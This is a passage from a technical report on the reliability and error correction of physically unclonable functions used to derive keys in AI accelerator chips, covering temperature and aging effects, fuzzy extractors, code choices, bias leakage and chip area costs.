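| SRAM at power-up | Nothing | About 2.5–6% at room temperature, up to 14% across temperatures | 7 nm | Very likely, but without public measurements |
| Purpose-built transistor cell | Nothing, but a custom layout | About 1 bit in 29,000 at 3 nm | 3 nm | Yes, on test chips |
| Oxide breakdown | No mask, but high-voltage circuits and a one-time stress | None seen at 40 nm, at 1 volt and above | N4P, as a product | Yes on N4P; only the related memory is qualified on N3P |
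| Contact formation | A waiver of the foundry's design rules | Below 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | Not stated | Only with the foundry's cooperation |
| Resistive memory | New materials and masks | Below 0.5% after ten years at 125°C; below 6 × 10⁻⁶ in a later design | 40 nm | No standard option |
| Magnetic memory | New materials and masks | None seen in 10,000 readings at 125°C | Not stated | No standard option |
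| Coating or enclosure | Special packaging and a measuring circuit | Depends on the enclosure and its environment | Does not depend on the node | In principle, if the cooling problem can be solved |

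## How temperature, supply voltage and aging change the bits

Most of the error rates so far come from new chips tested in a laboratory. An accelerator has to regenerate its key years after enrollment, when it may be hot from a training run or have spent a week on a repair shelf. Its readings can differ from the enrolled ones because of random noise, a change in temperature or supply voltage, or wear in the transistors. A remedy for one cause may not work for another. For example, voting over repeated readings reduces noise but can't correct a cell whose value has flipped because of heat.

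| Cause of error | How the cell behaves | What helps, apart from error correction |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Its value varies between readings under the same conditions | Voting, or masking nearly balanced cells |
| Temperature or voltage | It gives a wrong value while the conditions last, then recovers | Enrolling in the middle of the temperature range, or masking |
| Aging | It gives the wrong value more and more often, sometimes permanently | Controlling what the cell stores, or switching it off between readings |

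### Why a cell enrolled at 25°C flips when hot

Heat lowers the threshold voltages of the transistors in an SRAM cell and slows the charge moving through them, but not by exactly the same amount on each side of the cell. Suppose that at enrollment, at 25°C, the left pFET's threshold is 5 millivolts below the right one's, so the cell starts as a one. As the chip warms, the left threshold falls by 0.7 millivolts per degree and the right one by 0.8. By 85°C the right threshold has fallen 6 millivolts further than the left and is now 1 millivolt lower, so the cell usually starts as a zero. At −40°C the left threshold would be 11.5 millivolts below the right, making the cell more dependable than it was at enrollment.

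Other cells tend to flip in the cold instead, so errors increase as the temperature moves away from the enrollment temperature in either direction. Zeinzinger, Langer and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems*, show this with two closely related STMicroelectronics microcontrollers. They put 14 boards of each type in a temperature chamber and took 50 readings from each board at 10, 25 and 50°C. They compared the readings with a reference pattern for the same board at 25°C.

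| Microcontroller | Errors at 10°C | Errors at 25°C | Errors at 50°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| F401RE | 5.29% | 3.87% | 5.35% |
| F446RE | 6.79% | 4.24% | 7.72% |

The average error rates of the two types differ by less than half a percentage point at 25°C but by 2.4 points at 50°C, so they would look nearly equal in a test done only at room temperature. Error rates also vary between boards, and the worst F446RE reading at 50°C had 11.4% errors. These figures can't be applied to an accelerator, because the tested chips come from a 90-nanometer process and the test covered only 40 degrees of their rated range of −40 to 105°C.

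Zeinzinger and colleagues argue that only the difference from the enrollment temperature matters. Absolute temperature also matters a little, because thermal noise grows with it, by about 10% between 25 and 85°C. Their argument still suggests an easy improvement, which is to enroll the PUF in the middle of its temperature range. If an accelerator reads its PUF at anything from 15 to 85°C, enrolling it at 50°C instead of 25°C reduces the largest difference from 60 degrees to 35.

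FinFETs seem less sensitive to heat than flat transistors. Masoumian and colleagues call the effect of temperature on their 16-, 14- and 7-nanometer chips marginal. They suggest that heat increases both the effect of mismatch and the noise, so the two roughly cancel. Their highest error rate was 14%, compared with about 28% for 40-nanometer flat transistors in an earlier study they cite. However, they did not test the 7-nanometer chip below freezing, and they had no reading of its junction temperature (the temperature of the transistors).

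The striped bias in these memories can also grow with temperature. On the 14-nanometer chip, it stopped growing above about 15°C, but on the 7-nanometer chip, Masoumian and colleagues measured an almost steady increase up to 45°C, the highest temperature they tested. Accelerators run much hotter than that. If the bias keeps growing, cells weakly biased toward the value opposite their stripe's will flip, and the remaining bits will be easier to guess.

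### Steady voltage and sudden dips

A steady change in supply voltage has little effect on an SRAM PUF because it acts on both inverters equally. In *Detecting Recycled Commodity SoCs*, Gao, Ma and colleagues (2017) varied the supply of three microcontroller boards from 3.125 to 3.50 volts, around a normal value of 3.25, and found a negligible effect on errors. Bijnens and van der Leest report tests over a wider range, from 20% below normal to 20% above.

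Supply noise could also change the bits. A cell settles to its value during a brief part of power-up, and a voltage dip at that moment could favor one side if the two inverters draw from unequal supply lines. Masoumian and colleagues leave supply noise out of their simulations, citing an earlier finding that it is negligible. That may hold for a small chip, but none of these tests reproduces what happens in an accelerator, where thousands of arithmetic units can start or stop together and the resulting jump in current pulls the supply voltage down.

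The designer can avoid this supply noise by having the chip read the PUF early in startup, when the arithmetic units are still idle and the supply is about as quiet as it will ever be. If the chip must read the PUF again later to recover its key, the designer can put the PUF on a separately filtered supply or have the chip pause heavy computation for the few milliseconds a reading takes.

### How a cell wears down its own preference

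While a transistor is on, the voltage across its gate insulation traps charge there, which raises the transistor's threshold voltage over months and years. Engineers call this bias temperature instability (BTI) because it depends on the voltage, or bias, and heat accelerates it. It mainly affects pFETs, although newer insulating materials have made it more significant in nFETs too.

In an SRAM cell, the stress falls on the transistor that determined the cell's value. Suppose again that the left pFET starts to conduct at 0.30 volts and the right one at 0.32. The left one turns on first at power-up and stays on while the cell holds its value. If BTI raises its threshold to 0.31 volts, the gap between the two thresholds halves, and noise can overcome it more easily. If the threshold reaches 0.33 volts, the cell will usually start with the opposite value. Aging of the nFET that is on, in the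 opposite inverter, also weakens the cell's tendency to start with its original value.

This process can slow down because a weakened cell sometimes starts with the opposite value. While it holds that value, the other pFET ages, which restores some of the original lead. Wang and colleagues use this to explain why errors in their two-year test grew more slowly after the first year. The effect is strongest in a device that restarts often. In an accelerator that runs for months without a restart, a cell ages in one direction the whole time.

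Part of the damage reverses when the voltage is off, because much of the trapped charge escapes, quickly at first and then increasingly slowly. Santana-Andreo, Saraza-Canflanca and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability improvement of SRAM PUFs based on a detailed experimental study*, stressed individual 65-nanometer pFETs and found that most of the recovery took place within 100 seconds. A laboratory that lets a chip cool for an hour before reading it will therefore miss errors that an accelerator would encounter if it restarted right after months of use.

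### What aging tests have found

Waiting five years is impractical, so most researchers speed up aging with extra heat or voltage. The main tests use such different conditions that the sizes of the increases aren't directly comparable.

| Test | Process | Stress | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier accelerated test cited by Wang and colleagues | 65 nm | Equivalent to about two years | 5.3% | 7.2% |
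| Wang and colleagues | Not named | Two years at room temperature | 2.49% | 2.97% |
| Santana-Andreo and colleagues | 65 nm | 2.5 volts instead of 1.2 for 2.8 hours | 0.78% | 7.93%, then 5.33% after 14 days off |
| Masoumian and colleagues | 14 nm | 18 weeks at 75°C | 4–6% | Below 13% |

Wang and colleagues tested aging without accelerating it. From February 2017 to February 2019, they switched 16 microcontroller boards on and off every 5.4 seconds, about 11 million times each. Errors rose by 19% of their initial value, compared with 36% in the accelerated test. The share of ones and how much the bits differed between chips hardly changed, so aging made the PUFs noisier without making them easier to guess.

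They conclude that accelerated tests overestimate the damage. The evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because the two tests used different chips, and the older chips in the two-year test may age more slowly. The boards also had power only 70% of the time and restarted about 16,000 times a day, which let every cell recover often. The test is therefore more reassuring for a sensor that turns on only briefly than for an accelerator.

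The experiment by Santana-Andreo and colleagues is more informative about individual cells. They held 832 cells at their preferred values under more than twice the normal voltage. Of the 788 cells that had shown no errors beforehand, 91 were unstable immediately afterwards. Some recovered within two weeks, but others had switched permanently from always starting at one value to always starting at the other. A few recovered, became unstable again without further stress, and then recovered a second time. BTI alone can't explain all of this, and the team attributes part of it to damage in transistors that are off but have a high voltage between source and drain.

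Cells with the strongest preferences were the most reliable. The team measured each cell's preference by storing a value and lowering the supply voltage until the cell lost it, then doing the same with the opposite value. The 223 cells with the largest difference between the two voltages made no errors at any stage. Masking can therefore reduce aging errors too, if the cells it keeps have enough margin.

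The 14-nanometer test is the closest to an accelerator. Masoumian and colleagues kept two commercial boards at 75°C with their memories holding the power-up values, and read the memories at 25°C at intervals. The error rate rose by about 6 percentage points in 18 weeks. By their account, the error rate of older chips stayed below 14% at 90 nanometers and below 8% at 65 nanometers after several years.

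Their paper understates the contrast with older chips by comparing a monthly increase of 1–1.2% with the 0.74% that Wang and colleagues report. The first figure is in percentage points, but the second is relative to the initial error rate. In percentage points, the older chips' error rate rose by only 0.02 a month, about a fiftieth as fast. Much of that gap could come from differences in temperature and in how often the chips restarted, so it doesn't show that FinFETs age fifty times as fast.

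Few other aging results are available for advanced nodes. *SRAM PUF Quality and Reliability Comparison* (2017) describes the percentage of bits that aging made unstable as reasonably small in both 28-nanometer flat transistors and 16-nanometer FinFETs. Masoumian and colleagues cite the same work as showing a larger effect in the FinFETs. Libsch and Mori (2023) review BTI and related wear in nanosheets and other gate-all-around transistors, but not in PUFs. There appear to be no public aging measurements of SRAM PUFs below 14 nanometers.

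### Converting a stress test into years

To say how many years a stress test represents, researchers calculate an acceleration factor (AF), the ratio between the time a given amount of wear takes under normal conditions and the time it takes under stress:

AF = (V_stress / V_normal)^(α/n) × exp[(E / k) × (1/T_stress − 1/T_normal) × (1/n)]

V is the supply voltage and T the temperature in kelvins. E is the apparent activation energy, which determines how strongly heat affects the wear, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.62 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin. The exponents α and n describe how wear depends on voltage and time. Masoumian and colleagues set n to 0.25, so the threshold shift grows with the fourth root of time and doubles when the elapsed time increases 16-fold.

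They use α = 3.5 and E = −0.02 electronvolts. Their 14-nanometer test kept the voltage normal, so the first factor is 1, and only the temperatures matter:

1. 75°C is 348 kelvins and 25°C is 298, so the difference between the reciprocals is about −0.00048.
2. E/k is −232. Multiplying the two gives 0.112.
3. Dividing by n gives 0.447, and e^0.447 is 1.56.

Eighteen weeks at 75°C therefore count as 28 weeks at 25°C, or about half a year.

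The result is very sensitive to E. Gao and colleagues use the same formula and parameters for an oven at 80°C and report a factor of 11.03, but those parameters give 1.62. A factor of 11 would require an E of about −0.1 electronvolts. The 48 hours their boards spent in the oven raised errors by about one percentage point, and could represent either 22 days of normal use or just over three. For a chip that runs at 85°C for five years, the equivalent time at 25°C is about 8 years with their stated E and 68 years with −0.1 electronvolts.

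Voltage matters even more, because α/n is 14. A supply 5% above normal doubles the rate of aging, and one 10% above nearly quadruples it. By this formula, 2.8 hours of the 2.5-volt test by Santana-Andreo and colleagues, who used a different model, would equal about nine years at normal voltage. But the formula covers only BTI, and they found other damage too. A test at double the normal voltage may cause kinds of wear that would hardly occur in normal use.

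Extrapolating the number of errors is also risky. Masoumian and colleagues extend their monthly increase in a straight line and get a rise of at least 36 percentage points in three years, which would leave the PUF close to useless. The straight line conflicts with their own formula, in which wear slows over time.

### Storing the inverse value

A cell's wear depends on the value it stores, so a chip can benefit from aging by writing the opposite value into every cell after it reads the PUF. In the worked case, this turns on the right pFET, whose threshold rises from 0.32 volts toward 0.33 while the left one's stays at 0.30. The difference between the thresholds grows from 20 millivolts to 30, which makes the cell more reliable as it ages.

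In *Countering the effects of silicon aging on SRAM PUFs*, Maes and van der Leest (2014) tested several storage patterns in an accelerated aging experiment at 65 nanometers. Many caused less damage than leaving the power-up values in place, and some made the PUF more reliable over time. Storing these patterns requires no change to the PUF circuit and no work at the factory.

Inverse storage also worked at 14 nanometers. In an 18-week test by Masoumian and colleagues, errors fell by about 3 percentage points with it and rose by about 6 without it. In their simulations of about three years at 75°C, it reduced the share of cells that needed correction from 17.5% to 4.5%.

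An accelerator should store the inverse of the enrolled values, not of the latest reading. If noise makes a cell start with the wrong value, storing the inverse of that reading strengthens the mistake until the next restart, which may be months away. After a successful reconstruction, the chip can work out the enrolled values from the corrected reading.

Inverse storage also weakens security. An attacker who reads the inverse can recover the PUF reading by flipping every bit, so a chip that stores the inverse for months keeps the secret in powered memory all that time. Zeinzinger and colleagues recommend overwriting the reading so that nobody can find it in memory, and they add that this also counters aging, but overwriting it with its inverse does not hide it.

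If the PUF memory has its own power switch, turning it off after each reading is simple and may be better for an accelerator than inverse storage. BTI needs a voltage across the gate, so a block that is on for a few milliseconds at each startup should barely age, and it holds no data to read while it is off. Unlike inverse storage, this doesn't make the cells more dependable, and none of the aging tests above covers this approach.

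### What an accelerator would go through

Operators publish little about the temperatures and restarts of individual accelerators. An accelerator might plausibly run almost continuously for five years at a junction temperature around 75°C, with a few restarts a year. Some restarts would follow a software fault or an update, with the chip still warm. Others would follow servicing, with the chip at room temperature and, after a long enough break, partly recovered from aging.

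At 75°C, 18 weeks of the 14-nanometer test correspond to 18 weeks of this profile, so the test is not accelerated. Five years is 14.5 times as long, and the fourth root of 14.5 is 1.95, so the threshold shift would be nearly twice as large. In the earlier model of skew and noise, a shift that raises errors from 5% to 11% in 18 weeks would raise them to about 19% in five years. If the chip is also far enough from its enrollment temperature that this alone would raise errors from 5% to 11%, the total is about 22%. These are rough estimates from two boards on a different process, and they assume that the memory stays on and holds its power-up values. They show how much a designer could gain by not leaving the memory in that state.

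Carmakers have the most demanding published requirements for comparison. *Physically unclonable function in 28nm fdsoi technology achieving high reliability* (Choi, Karpinskyy et al., 2020) presents a PUF that Samsung developed for cars. According to a trade report, EIS's *ISSCC* (2020), the PUF works at junction temperatures from −40 to 150°C, and its reliability figures allow for 15 years of simulated aging. Each bit comes from comparing the threshold voltages of two logic gates. The factory measures every pair several times at different temperatures and discards about 25% of the pairs. Voting and error correction deal with the remaining errors, and the chip checks each regenerated key against a stored code.

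Synopsys now also sells an SRAM PUF for cars. Neustadter, Schrijen and Simons (2026) write in *Industry's First Certified Automotive-Grade PUF* that the company has characterized its technology from −40 to 150°C and over decades of accelerated aging, but they give no error rates.

The automotive temperature range easily covers conditions in a data center, where an accelerator will never start at −40°C. But a car driven for an hour and a half a day runs for only about 8,200 hours in 15 years, while an accelerator that works continuously runs for nearly 44,000 hours in five. An automotive qualification is therefore good evidence about hot and cold starts, but a buyer still has to ask how many powered hours the aging test represented, at what temperature, and what the cells were storing.

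### Choosing the worst-case error rate

The error-correcting code has to handle the worst reading the chip will ever produce, so the average error rate is the wrong basis for choosing it. A designer can work toward a suitable figure in four steps:

1. Decide how often a key may fail. If a million accelerators each restart 12 times a year for five years, they reconstruct 60 million keys. A key failure rate of one in a million would mean about 60 failures, and one in a billion would probably mean none.
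2. Measure many chips from different production lots at the hottest and coldest temperatures at which they will read the PUF, and use the worst chips, not the average.
3. Age some of them under realistic stored values, and read them at those same temperatures soon after the stress ends, before they recover.
4. Add a margin for chance and for whatever the tests did not cover. With a true error rate of 12%, a 1,000-bit reading has 120 errors on average, but once in several hundred readings it will have more than 150.

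Samsung's figures illustrate the first step. The chip's target key failure rate is 2.11 × 10⁻¹⁵, which keeps the chance of any failure below one in a million even if a car generates a key every second for 15 years. According to EIS, the correction meets this target if at most 8.62% of the remaining bits are wrong. The report also gives a key failure rate of 1.41 × 10⁻⁶⁴ under the worst conditions. Nobody could observe a rate that low, so it must come from a calculation and is only as reliable as the assumptions behind it. In practice, it means the measured error rate was far below the 8.62% limit.

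The design example by Masoumian and colleagues has a much smaller margin. They take a worst-case error rate of 12% from a simulation of typical 7-nanometer transistors and choose a code that fails about once in a billion attempts at that rate. Their own 16-nanometer chip reached 14% when new, and the example does not allow for aging. The public FinFET data do not cover the third step, because the team read new chips at different temperatures but read aged chips only at 25°C.

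Vendors of SRAM PUFs allow for more noise. Bijnens and van der Leest report average noise below about 15% under all their test conditions, and a failure rate below one in a billion even if noise rises to 25%. Intrinsic ID's *The Reliability of SRAM PUF* describes a simulation of 10 billion key reconstructions at 25% noise, of which four failed. That supports the claimed rate, though only barely at 95% confidence. The simulation tests the error-correcting code, not the silicon, so it can't show whether noise in a five-year-old accelerator would stay below 25%.

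Without aging data at 5 or 3 nanometers, a designer who leaves the power-up values in place would be unwise to plan for an error rate below 25%, and the estimate of 22% suggests that even 25% leaves little margin. If the chip switches the PUF off between readings or stores the inverse values, about 15% to 20% looks more reasonable, provided measurements on the actual process confirm it. Retrying helps when noise causes a failure, and letting the chip cool may help when heat does, but if aging causes more errors than the code can correct, the key may be permanently lost.

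## Error correction and what it costs

An accelerator has room for thousands of spare PUF cells, so correcting errors uses very little of its silicon. Keeping the helper data from revealing the key is harder, and so is testing the decoder, the circuit that corrects the errors.

### The code-offset method

An error-correcting code is a set of bit strings, called codewords, that differ from one another in many positions. If a few bits of a codeword flip, the original is still the closest codeword. The simplest example is a repetition code, which writes each bit several times. With three copies, 0 becomes 000 and 1 becomes 111, and a majority vote corrects one error in each group.

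A PUF reading isn't a codeword, so the code-offset method stores the difference between the two. It uses XOR, an operation that compares two strings and gives 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. Suppose a PUF has six cells, which read 101 100 at enrollment:

1. The chip picks two random bits, 1 and 0, and encodes them as the codeword 111 000.
2. It XORs the codeword with the reading to get the helper data, 010 100.
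3. It hashes the reading to make the key, stores the helper data and discards everything else.
4. At a later power-up, the third cell flips and the PUF reads 100 100.
5. The chip XORs this reading with the helper data. The original reading cancels out, leaving the codeword with one error, 110 000.
6. A majority vote in each group restores 111 000.
7. The chip XORs this codeword with the helper data, recovers 101 100 and hashes it to the same key.

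Someone who sees the helper data learns that the first and third cells match and the second differs, so the first group reads either 101 or 010. One unknown bit remains in each group, so the six cells provide two secret bits. The hash condenses the partly known reading into a shorter key.

Code-offset followed by hashing is a fuzzy extractor, as defined in *Fuzzy Extractors* (Dodis, Reyzin and Smith, 2007). It guarantees that any reading with few enough errors will reproduce the key, and that the key looks almost uniformly random even to someone who has the helper data. The second guarantee requires only that the reading have enough min-entropy, however its bits are distributed.

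Two variants are useful for an accelerator. The syndrome construction stores only the relations between cells, which takes four bits in the example instead of six and reveals the same information. A chip can also derive its key from the random bits instead of the reading, which lets it enroll again later with a fresh reading and keep the same key.

### A design for 5% errors

Suppose that each bit has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. Many SRAM memories have error rates near this at room temperature. A 7-fold repetition code gives a wrong bit only if at least four of the seven cells are wrong:

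P = Σ C(7, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(7−k), for k from 4 to 7, ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻⁴

A second code can correct these rarer errors. The Golay code encodes 12 bits as 23 and corrects up to three errors among them. It fails when four or more of the 23 bits are wrong, which has a probability of about 8,855 × (1.94 × 10⁻⁴)⁴, or 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹, where 8,855 is the number of ways to choose four positions from 23.

A 256-bit key needs 22 of these blocks, which provide 264 bits and use 22 × 23 × 7 = 3,542 cells. One failed block ruins the key, so the key failure rate is about 22 times the block rate, or 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. If 100,000 accelerators restart every day for five years, they reconstruct their keys a total of 182.5 million times. The expected number of failures is 0.05, so the chance of even one is about 5%.

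The formula gives an average failure rate over many chips. Delvaux, Gu and colleagues (2015), in *Helper Data Algorithms for PUF-Based Key Generation*, show that this average holds even when some cells are much noisier than others, provided the cells are independent. But a chip that happens to have several unstable cells in the same block will fail far more often than the rest. The few failures would therefore tend to come from the same chips, which the factory could try to find and reject.

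Delvaux and colleagues also recommend enrolling the majority value of several readings, which takes slightly more factory time but no extra circuitry on the chip. In the earlier model of skew and noise, if two single readings disagree in 5% of bits, a single reading differs from the cells' preferred values in only about 3.5%. That drop in the error rate would by itself reduce this design's key failure rate about 200-fold.

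The design is much too weak for the worst-case error rates a hot or aged SRAM PUF might reach. At a 15% error rate, about one key in 290 would fail. Restoring a failure rate below one in a billion would take 19-fold repetition and 9,614 cells, or 1.2 kilobytes. At 25%, it would take about 43-fold repetition and 21,758 cells, or 2.7 kilobytes. Synopsys needs only one kilobyte, and Bijnens and van der Leest report an average failure rate below 10⁻¹². If both figures apply to the same product at 15% noise, that product must use a more efficient code than this design does.

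The Golay decoder also can't detect when it has failed. There are 2,048 ways to have three or fewer errors in 23 bits, which is exactly the number of error patterns the code can distinguish. A block with four errors therefore always looks like a different codeword with three or fewer, and the decoder returns the wrong answer. The chip needs a separate check, such as a stored hash of the key, to detect the failure and try again.

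### A design for a much quieter PUF

The 3-nanometer PUF from Vermont and Marvell has an error rate of 3.48 × 10⁻⁵. If every bit independently has this chance of error at each reading, the same 100,000 accelerators would fail about 1.6 million times in five years without error correction, or once in every 113 attempts. If the errors instead came from a few permanently bad cells, about 890 of the accelerators would fail every time and the rest would never fail.

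With errors this rare, the chip can leave out the repetition code. The Golay code alone needs 506 cells and has a key failure rate of about 2.9 × 10⁻¹³, or 0.00005 expected failures across the fleet.

Leaving out error correction altogether is hard to justify. In *Improving the Reliability of FPGA CRO PUFs*, Cook, Tripp and colleagues describe a ring-oscillator PUF with an error rate below one in a million and suggest that many applications could use it without a correcting code. At exactly one in a million, a 256-bit key would fail once in about 3,900 attempts, or nearly 47,000 times across the fleet. Cook and colleagues tested six chips, so their results also provide little evidence about rare bad cells.

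### What masking saves

Masking can bring a noisy PUF closer to the quiet one. The next table assumes that masking cuts a 5% error rate to 0.22%, the smaller of the two reductions on NVIDIA's test chip. It also assumes that masking discards 31% of cells, as on the chip that He and colleagues tested. The mask map uses one bit per cell.

| Design | Cells on the chip | Helper data | Position map | Key failure rate | Fleet failures in five years |
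|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% errors, 7-fold repetition and Golay | 3,542 | 3,542 bits | None | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.05 |
| Masked to 0.22%, 3-fold repetition and Golay | About 2,200 | 1,518 bits | 2,200 bits | 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ | Almost none |
| Masked to 0.22%, Golay only | About 733 | 506 bits | 733 bits | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | About 760 |
| 3.48 × 10⁻⁵ errors, Golay only | 506 | 506 bits | None | 2.9 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.00005 |

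Masking with 3-fold repetition reduces the number of cells by more than a third and makes the key far more reliable, but it saves no storage because the map is larger than the reduction in helper data. Masking with the Golay code alone saves both cells and storage, but it results in hundreds of failures that the accelerators would have to fix by retrying.

*A Reliable Low-area Low-power PUF-based Key Generator*, by Böhm, Bucci and colleagues, describes a similar compromise in a module from the chip maker Infineon. The module uses 1,056 cells for a 128-bit key. The design selects stable cells in advance and needs only a simple correcting code for the rest.

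Compression can shrink the map, as Hiller and Sigl show for helper data generally in *Increasing the Efficiency of Syndrome Coding for PUFs with Helper Data Compression*. The saving depends on the fraction of cells the chip discards. If 5% of cells are bad, the map can be stored as a short list of the gaps between them, and the theoretical minimum is about 0.29 bits per cell. At 31%, the minimum is 0.89 bits, so compression can save at most 11% and is hardly worth the extra logic.

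### How a slight bias gives the key away

The 7-fold design has 3,542 cells but only 264 secret bits, so its helper data can reveal up to 3,278 bits of information about the reading. The standard bound subtracts this number from the min-entropy of the whole reading. If each cell holds less than about 0.925 bits of min-entropy, the total is below 3,278 and the bound guarantees no secrecy. A PUF falls below this limit when just 52.7% of its bits are ones. Guaranteeing a full 256 bits would require 0.998 bits per cell, which no real memory can be expected to provide.

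When cells favor one value, the helper data leak part of the secret. Suppose an attacker learns from the helper data that a group of seven cells reads either 1110110 or 0001001. If 1s and 0s are equally common, the two readings are equally likely. If 58% of cells favor 1, the reading with five 1s is 2.6 times as likely as the other, and an attacker who picks it is right 72% of the time. Averaged over all patterns, picking the likelier reading succeeds 67% of the time, so the group holds 0.58 bits of min-entropy instead of 1. More repetition makes this worse, because each extra cell gives further evidence about the same secret bit.

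Delvaux and colleagues derive this exact result for repetition codes and argue that the standard bound is far too pessimistic for them. Applying their formula to the repetition code and the standard bound only to the Golay code gives a better estimate for the whole design. The guarantee then reaches zero when 60.4% of cells favor 1, not 52.7%. But at 58%, the bias in the strongest stripes on the 7-nanometer Xilinx chip, the guarantee is still only about 50 bits. An attacker may have no practical way to exploit the missing 206 bits, but a verifier could not prove that.

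Maes, van der Leest and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Secure Key Generation from Biased PUFs* about a published design that combines 8-fold repetition with a 24-bit Golay code. The design makes a 128-bit key with 52 bits in reserve, but is secure only if the share of ones is between 41.8% and 58.2%. They use average entropy, which is less strict than min-entropy.

A strict proof that the hashed key is secure requires more cells. By a theorem from Dodis and colleagues, the hash input needs 198 more bits of min-entropy than the key's length to make the key indistinguishable from random except with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The 7-fold design would then need 38 blocks (6,118 cells) instead of 22. Designers usually avoid this by treating the hash as a perfectly random function, which is a reasonable working assumption but not a proof.

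### Debiasing and better codes

Using more blocks and hashing them all together works well against a slight bias, but each block contributes less as the bias grows, and nothing once the bias exceeds 60.4%. The microcontroller memories that Wang and colleagues measured are past this limit, with 62.7% ones.

Debiasing removes the bias before error correction. The oldest method, from John von Neumann, reads the cells in pairs. It discards 00 and 11 and keeps the first bit of 01 or 10. If each cell has the same chance of being 1, 01 and 10 are equally likely whatever that chance is, so the remaining bits are unbiased. The chip stores a record of which pairs to use.

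This method discards at least three-quarters of the cells. In an example from Maes and colleagues, a PUF with 30% ones needs 5,334 cells to provide 1,000 bits reliably. Keeping both bits of each surviving pair reduces this to 2,794 cells. The second bit is always the opposite of the first, which would normally be a serious weakness, but the repetition code's helper data already reveal such relations, so keeping both bits leaks nothing more. Going through the discarded pairs again in groups of four reduces the overhead to about 1.5 cells per bit.

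A code that uses cells more efficiently also leaks less. BCH codes can correct many errors in a long block. One BCH code in a comparison by Delvaux and colleagues encodes 148 bits as 511 and corrects 53 errors. Two such blocks would provide 296 bits from 1,022 cells. At a 5% error rate, the key would fail about 5.5 times in ten million attempts, or about 100 times across the fleet, so the designer would have to accept some retries or correct more errors per block.

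The next table compares how many cells each remedy needs to guarantee 256 bits of min-entropy. It assumes that cells are independent and equally biased, and that the hash behaves like a perfectly random function. The debiasing figures are averages, so a real design would need some spare cells.

| Design | 50% ones | 55% ones | 58% ones | 60% ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7-fold repetition and Golay, with extra blocks | 3,542 | 7,567 | 18,354 | 116,242 |
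| Debiased pairs, 8-fold repetition and Golay | 8,096 | 8,178 | 8,309 | 8,433 |
| BCH blocks of 511 cells | 1,022 | 2,044 | 3,577 | 9,709 |
| Golay only, for the 3.48 × 10⁻⁵ error rate | 506 | 667 | 851 | 1,012 |

A low-noise PUF tolerates bias far better because its helper data leaks less information. This is a stronger reason to use a purpose-built cell than the area it saves, since even 116,242 cells would fit in 15 kilobytes of SRAM.

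Debiasing can leave bits biased if the bias varies across the memory, as it did on the striped Xilinx chip. If a designer paired a cell that is 1 58% of the time with a cell that is 1 42% of the time, the pair would be 10 almost twice as often as 01, and 66% of the debiased bits would have the same value. Both cells in a pair must therefore come from the same kind of stripe. Debiasing also doesn't correct for cells that take the same values as their neighbors.

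Von Neumann debiasing can also leak information when a chip enrolls more than once, because noise changes which pairs survive each time and an attacker can compare the records. Maes and colleagues note that repeated enrollments with ordinary code-offset reveal no more than a single one. They offer a variant of the debiasing that marks discarded pairs as missing instead of removing them, which is safe to repeat but needs a stronger code. Later work has looked for more efficient methods, and *Rejection Sampling Schemes for Extracting Uniform Distribution from Biased PUFs* (Ueno, Kazumori and Homma, 2020) proposes one.

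### Area and time on a real chip

Vendors publish the size of complete blocks, which include key derivation and attack protection as well as error correction. The first three rows below cover SRAM PUFs from Intrinsic ID's *QuiddiKey X00 HW Root-of-Trust IP*. The last covers a digital PUF from Crypto Quantique, as described by Design & Reuse.

| Block | SRAM for the PUF | Logic gates | Clock cycles to the key | Helper data |
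|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuiddiKey 100 | 2–4 kB | 39,000–64,000 | 49,000–68,000 | 1,000 bytes |
| QuiddiKey 300 | 4–6 kB | 51,000–81,000 | 45,000–69,000 | 580 or 852 bytes |
| QuiddiKey 400, for cars | 16 kB | 115,000–165,000 | 77,000–95,000 | 788 bytes |
| Crypto Quantique | Not applicable | Under 30,000, with the PUF | Not given | Not given |

Even the largest QuiddiKey block is tiny next to an accelerator. In the 65-nanometer design by Lee and colleagues, an encryption circuit with about 142,000 gates covers 0.49 square millimeters. At that density, the largest QuiddiKey block would take up about 0.57 square millimeters, or 0.07% of an 800-square-millimeter die, and gates at 5 or 3 nanometers are many times smaller. The block's 16 kilobytes of SRAM are about 0.03% of the roughly 50 megabytes a large accelerator might contain.

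The time is negligible too. Even with a slow 100-megahertz clock, 95,000 cycles take less than a millisecond, and the chip normally runs them once per startup.

The PUF is usually a small part of the block. Lee and colleagues' simulated PUF, with masking and voting but no correcting code, adds only about 3,900 gates to a 256-bit encryption circuit. The complete vendor blocks are 8 to 42 times as large. Much of the extra logic in the automotive version probably detects and corrects faults in the block itself. Intrinsic ID's *QuiddiKey 400 Hardware IP* (2023) lists fault detection and correction as features, along with self-tests and health checks on the SRAM.

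### Testing a decoder

Error correction makes manufacturing defects harder to find, as Delvaux and colleagues point out. If a defect left the decoder in the 7-fold design able to correct only two errors per block instead of three, the key failure rate would rise about a thousandfold, to 2.8 × 10⁻⁷. A chip with this defect would almost certainly pass a factory test that only regenerates the key, because blocks with three errors are rare. If all 100,000 accelerators had the defect, they would have about 50 key failures over five years, whereas without it they would probably have none.

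The factory therefore has to feed artificial errors into the decoder and check that it corrects them. But factories normally test logic by connecting its registers into long chains and reading out their contents, which could include the PUF reading or the key. A built-in self-test avoids exposing them by running the check inside the chip and reporting only whether it passed. Designers then have to verify that the test finds real defects and that nobody can use it to extract secrets.

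Simple codes are easier to verify. A Golay decoder has a 23-bit input, so a simulation can try all 8.4 million possible inputs. A 511-bit BCH block has too many inputs for this, so engineers have to rely on proofs and samples. A few thousand extra cells are negligible on an accelerator, so it makes sense to choose the code that is easiest to check. With a noisy SRAM PUF, however, simple repetition leaks the most, so the designer has to add debiasing or accept a more complicated decoder. A low-noise, purpose-built PUF can use the Golay code alone and needs neither.

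### Where to keep the helper data

Foundries don't offer flash memory on 5- or 3-nanometer logic dies, so an accelerator has to keep its helper data in on-chip fuses, as Kudva and colleagues did, or off the chip. Cook and colleagues describe storing it in a separate memory chip, and Bijnens and van der Leest also mention the cloud.

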